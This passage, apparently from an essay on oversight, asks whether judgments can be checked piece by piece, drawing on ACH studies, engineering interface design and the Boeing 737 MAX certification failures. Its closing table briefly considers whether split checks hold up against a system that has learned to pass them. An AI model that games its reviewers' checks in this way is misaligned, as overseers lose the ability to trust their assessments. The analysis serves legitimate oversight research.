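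Other tests give little reason to think the result was a fluke. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that, among the same analysts, the trained group gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities for the four tribes. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) used evidence from sources of varying reliability and again found no benefit. In 2020, Enide Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case. Those trained in ACH looked for evidence that might clear the suspect, but so did those who had only read about bias.

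The result most favourable to analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in Dhami and colleagues' review of earlier work comes from a 2008 experiment with 24 people. ACH made those with no experience of analysis less biased towards their first hypothesis, but it didn't help experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with.

Britain's Ministry of Defence teaches a different version of Heuer's method. Its analysts ask how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, score the answer from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. That question is closer to the one Bayes' theorem requires, and a checker could answer it for one item at a time. But the theorem requires starting from base rates and multiplying the likelihoods, so adding the scores can still give the wrong result.

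### Designing the parts separately

Engineers can often test the parts of a design, which makes separate checks much more reliable than they are for research priorities or strategic assessments. An interface specification lists what each part must provide to the others and what it will receive from them. Suppose a satellite can weigh at most 500 kg. If four teams each agree to keep their part below 120 kg, someone can weigh each part without knowing what it does, and if all four pass, the satellite will be light enough.

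Setting the limits is itself a holistic judgment. The camera team may find that another 5 kg would double the sharpness of its pictures, while the battery team could save 5 kg with almost no drawback. If neither team knows this about the other, both will pass their checks and the satellite will be worse than it could have been. The instrument teams for Cassini, a spacecraft sent to Saturn in 1997, addressed this by trading allowances of mass, power, data and money with one another. Each team could then see how much other teams valued an extra kilogram without having to understand their instruments.

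Where engineers draw the boundaries also matters. In "On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules" (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways to divide a small indexing program. The obvious way gave each step of the calculation its own module, but every module then depended on how the program stored its text and had to change if the storage did. In Parnas's alternative, one module handled the storage, and the others could get characters only by calling it. Each module hid from the others one decision that was likely to change. This resembles what Simon called near-decomposability, except that here the designer deliberately makes the connections between parts weak.

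IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, shows how well splitting a design into separately checkable pieces can work. Earlier IBM computers had been largely incompatible. For System/360, a small group of architects first defined the instructions that every model had to execute and a standard connection for equipment such as disk and tape drives. Separate teams then built machines of very different speeds and prices, and each could test its machine against the definition. Other companies were soon selling drives that worked with IBM's computers, even though they had not helped design the processors.

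The same project's operating system, OS/360, was late and full of errors. Fred Brooks, who managed its development, had wanted all the programmers to see the details of one another's work, and he criticised Parnas's approach in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). In the 1995 edition he wrote that Parnas had been right. IBM's hardware succeeded, but it still required holistic judgment. Managers had to decide that compatibility was worth more than the best possible design for each machine, and they could not have settled that by testing a component such as a disk drive.

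An interface can fail because a team ignores its specification. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after one program reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds instead of the specified newton-seconds, which made the numbers wrong by a factor of about 4.45. A separate check of the units would have caught the mistake, so this case supports checking pieces more carefully.

Failures are more troubling when every part meets its specification. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to convert. The navigation system shut down, and the rocket broke apart less than a minute after launch. The official inquiry found that the navigation system's specification did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so someone who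 tested the system against it would have approved the system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Faulty readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

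The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how the agency had approved the aircraft. The panel included experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its October 2019 report found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about MCAS was scattered across documents that went to different groups, and Boeing had not consistently updated them as the design changed.

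One important change was that Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing had first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. At low speeds, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and needed a signal from only one sensor. Approval of the first version did not cover the second, even if much of the paperwork looked the same.

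The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It thought FAA specialists who understood the whole function would probably have asked for a special analysis, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The panel also criticised the FAA's practice of concentrating on what had changed since earlier models, and recommended that it consider how changes affect the entire aircraft.

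The US National Transportation Safety Board described another missing connection in September 2019. Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if the stabiliser moved by itself, and assumed that they would quickly correct it, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this movement. That failure also set off several alarms, including a violent shaking of the control column. The pilots on the two flights therefore had to work out how several simultaneous problems were related, which the single problem in the test had not required.

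Fragmented assessment was only one of the causes. Relying on one sensor was questionable by itself, and a reviewer could have exposed the problem by asking what would happen if that sensor failed, without examining the whole aircraft. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice that two of its pilots had misled an FAA group about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one prosecutors charged. The case shows that when reviewers check a design in parts, they can overlook connections between the parts, and the company that writes the documents has a great deal of control over what they see.

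The repair changed both the parts and how they interacted. The new software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract. Each of these behaviours is easy to test separately now that two accidents have shown what to test.

### The three kinds of judgment compared

The table compares research priorities, strategic assessments and design trade-offs on the five premises of the case for splitting.

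| Premise | Research priorities | Strategic assessments | Design trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can find a suitable split | Usually, since funders have standard criteria, but these may miss what is special about a project | Only if someone thinks of the right hypothesis | Often for familiar products, once someone has chosen the interfaces |
| The pieces are self-contained | Spending figures are; tractability and importance need a shared definition of the problem | Reported facts often are; what they imply depends on other facts | Mostly, if the interface covers every important link |
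| People judge the pieces more reliably than the whole | Likely for facts and costs, unknown for importance and tractability | Likely for single facts, but ACH did not improve conclusions in tests | Usually, because engineers can test parts |
| The combined verdicts settle the whole | Rarely; NIH asks for a separate overall score | No, if the rule ignores base rates and links between items | Often, but someone must also test the whole design |
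| The split survives a system that has learned to pass the checks | Doubtful if the system defines the problem | Doubtful if the system chooses the hypotheses and evidence | Better with physical tests, worse if reviewers depend on the designer's documents |
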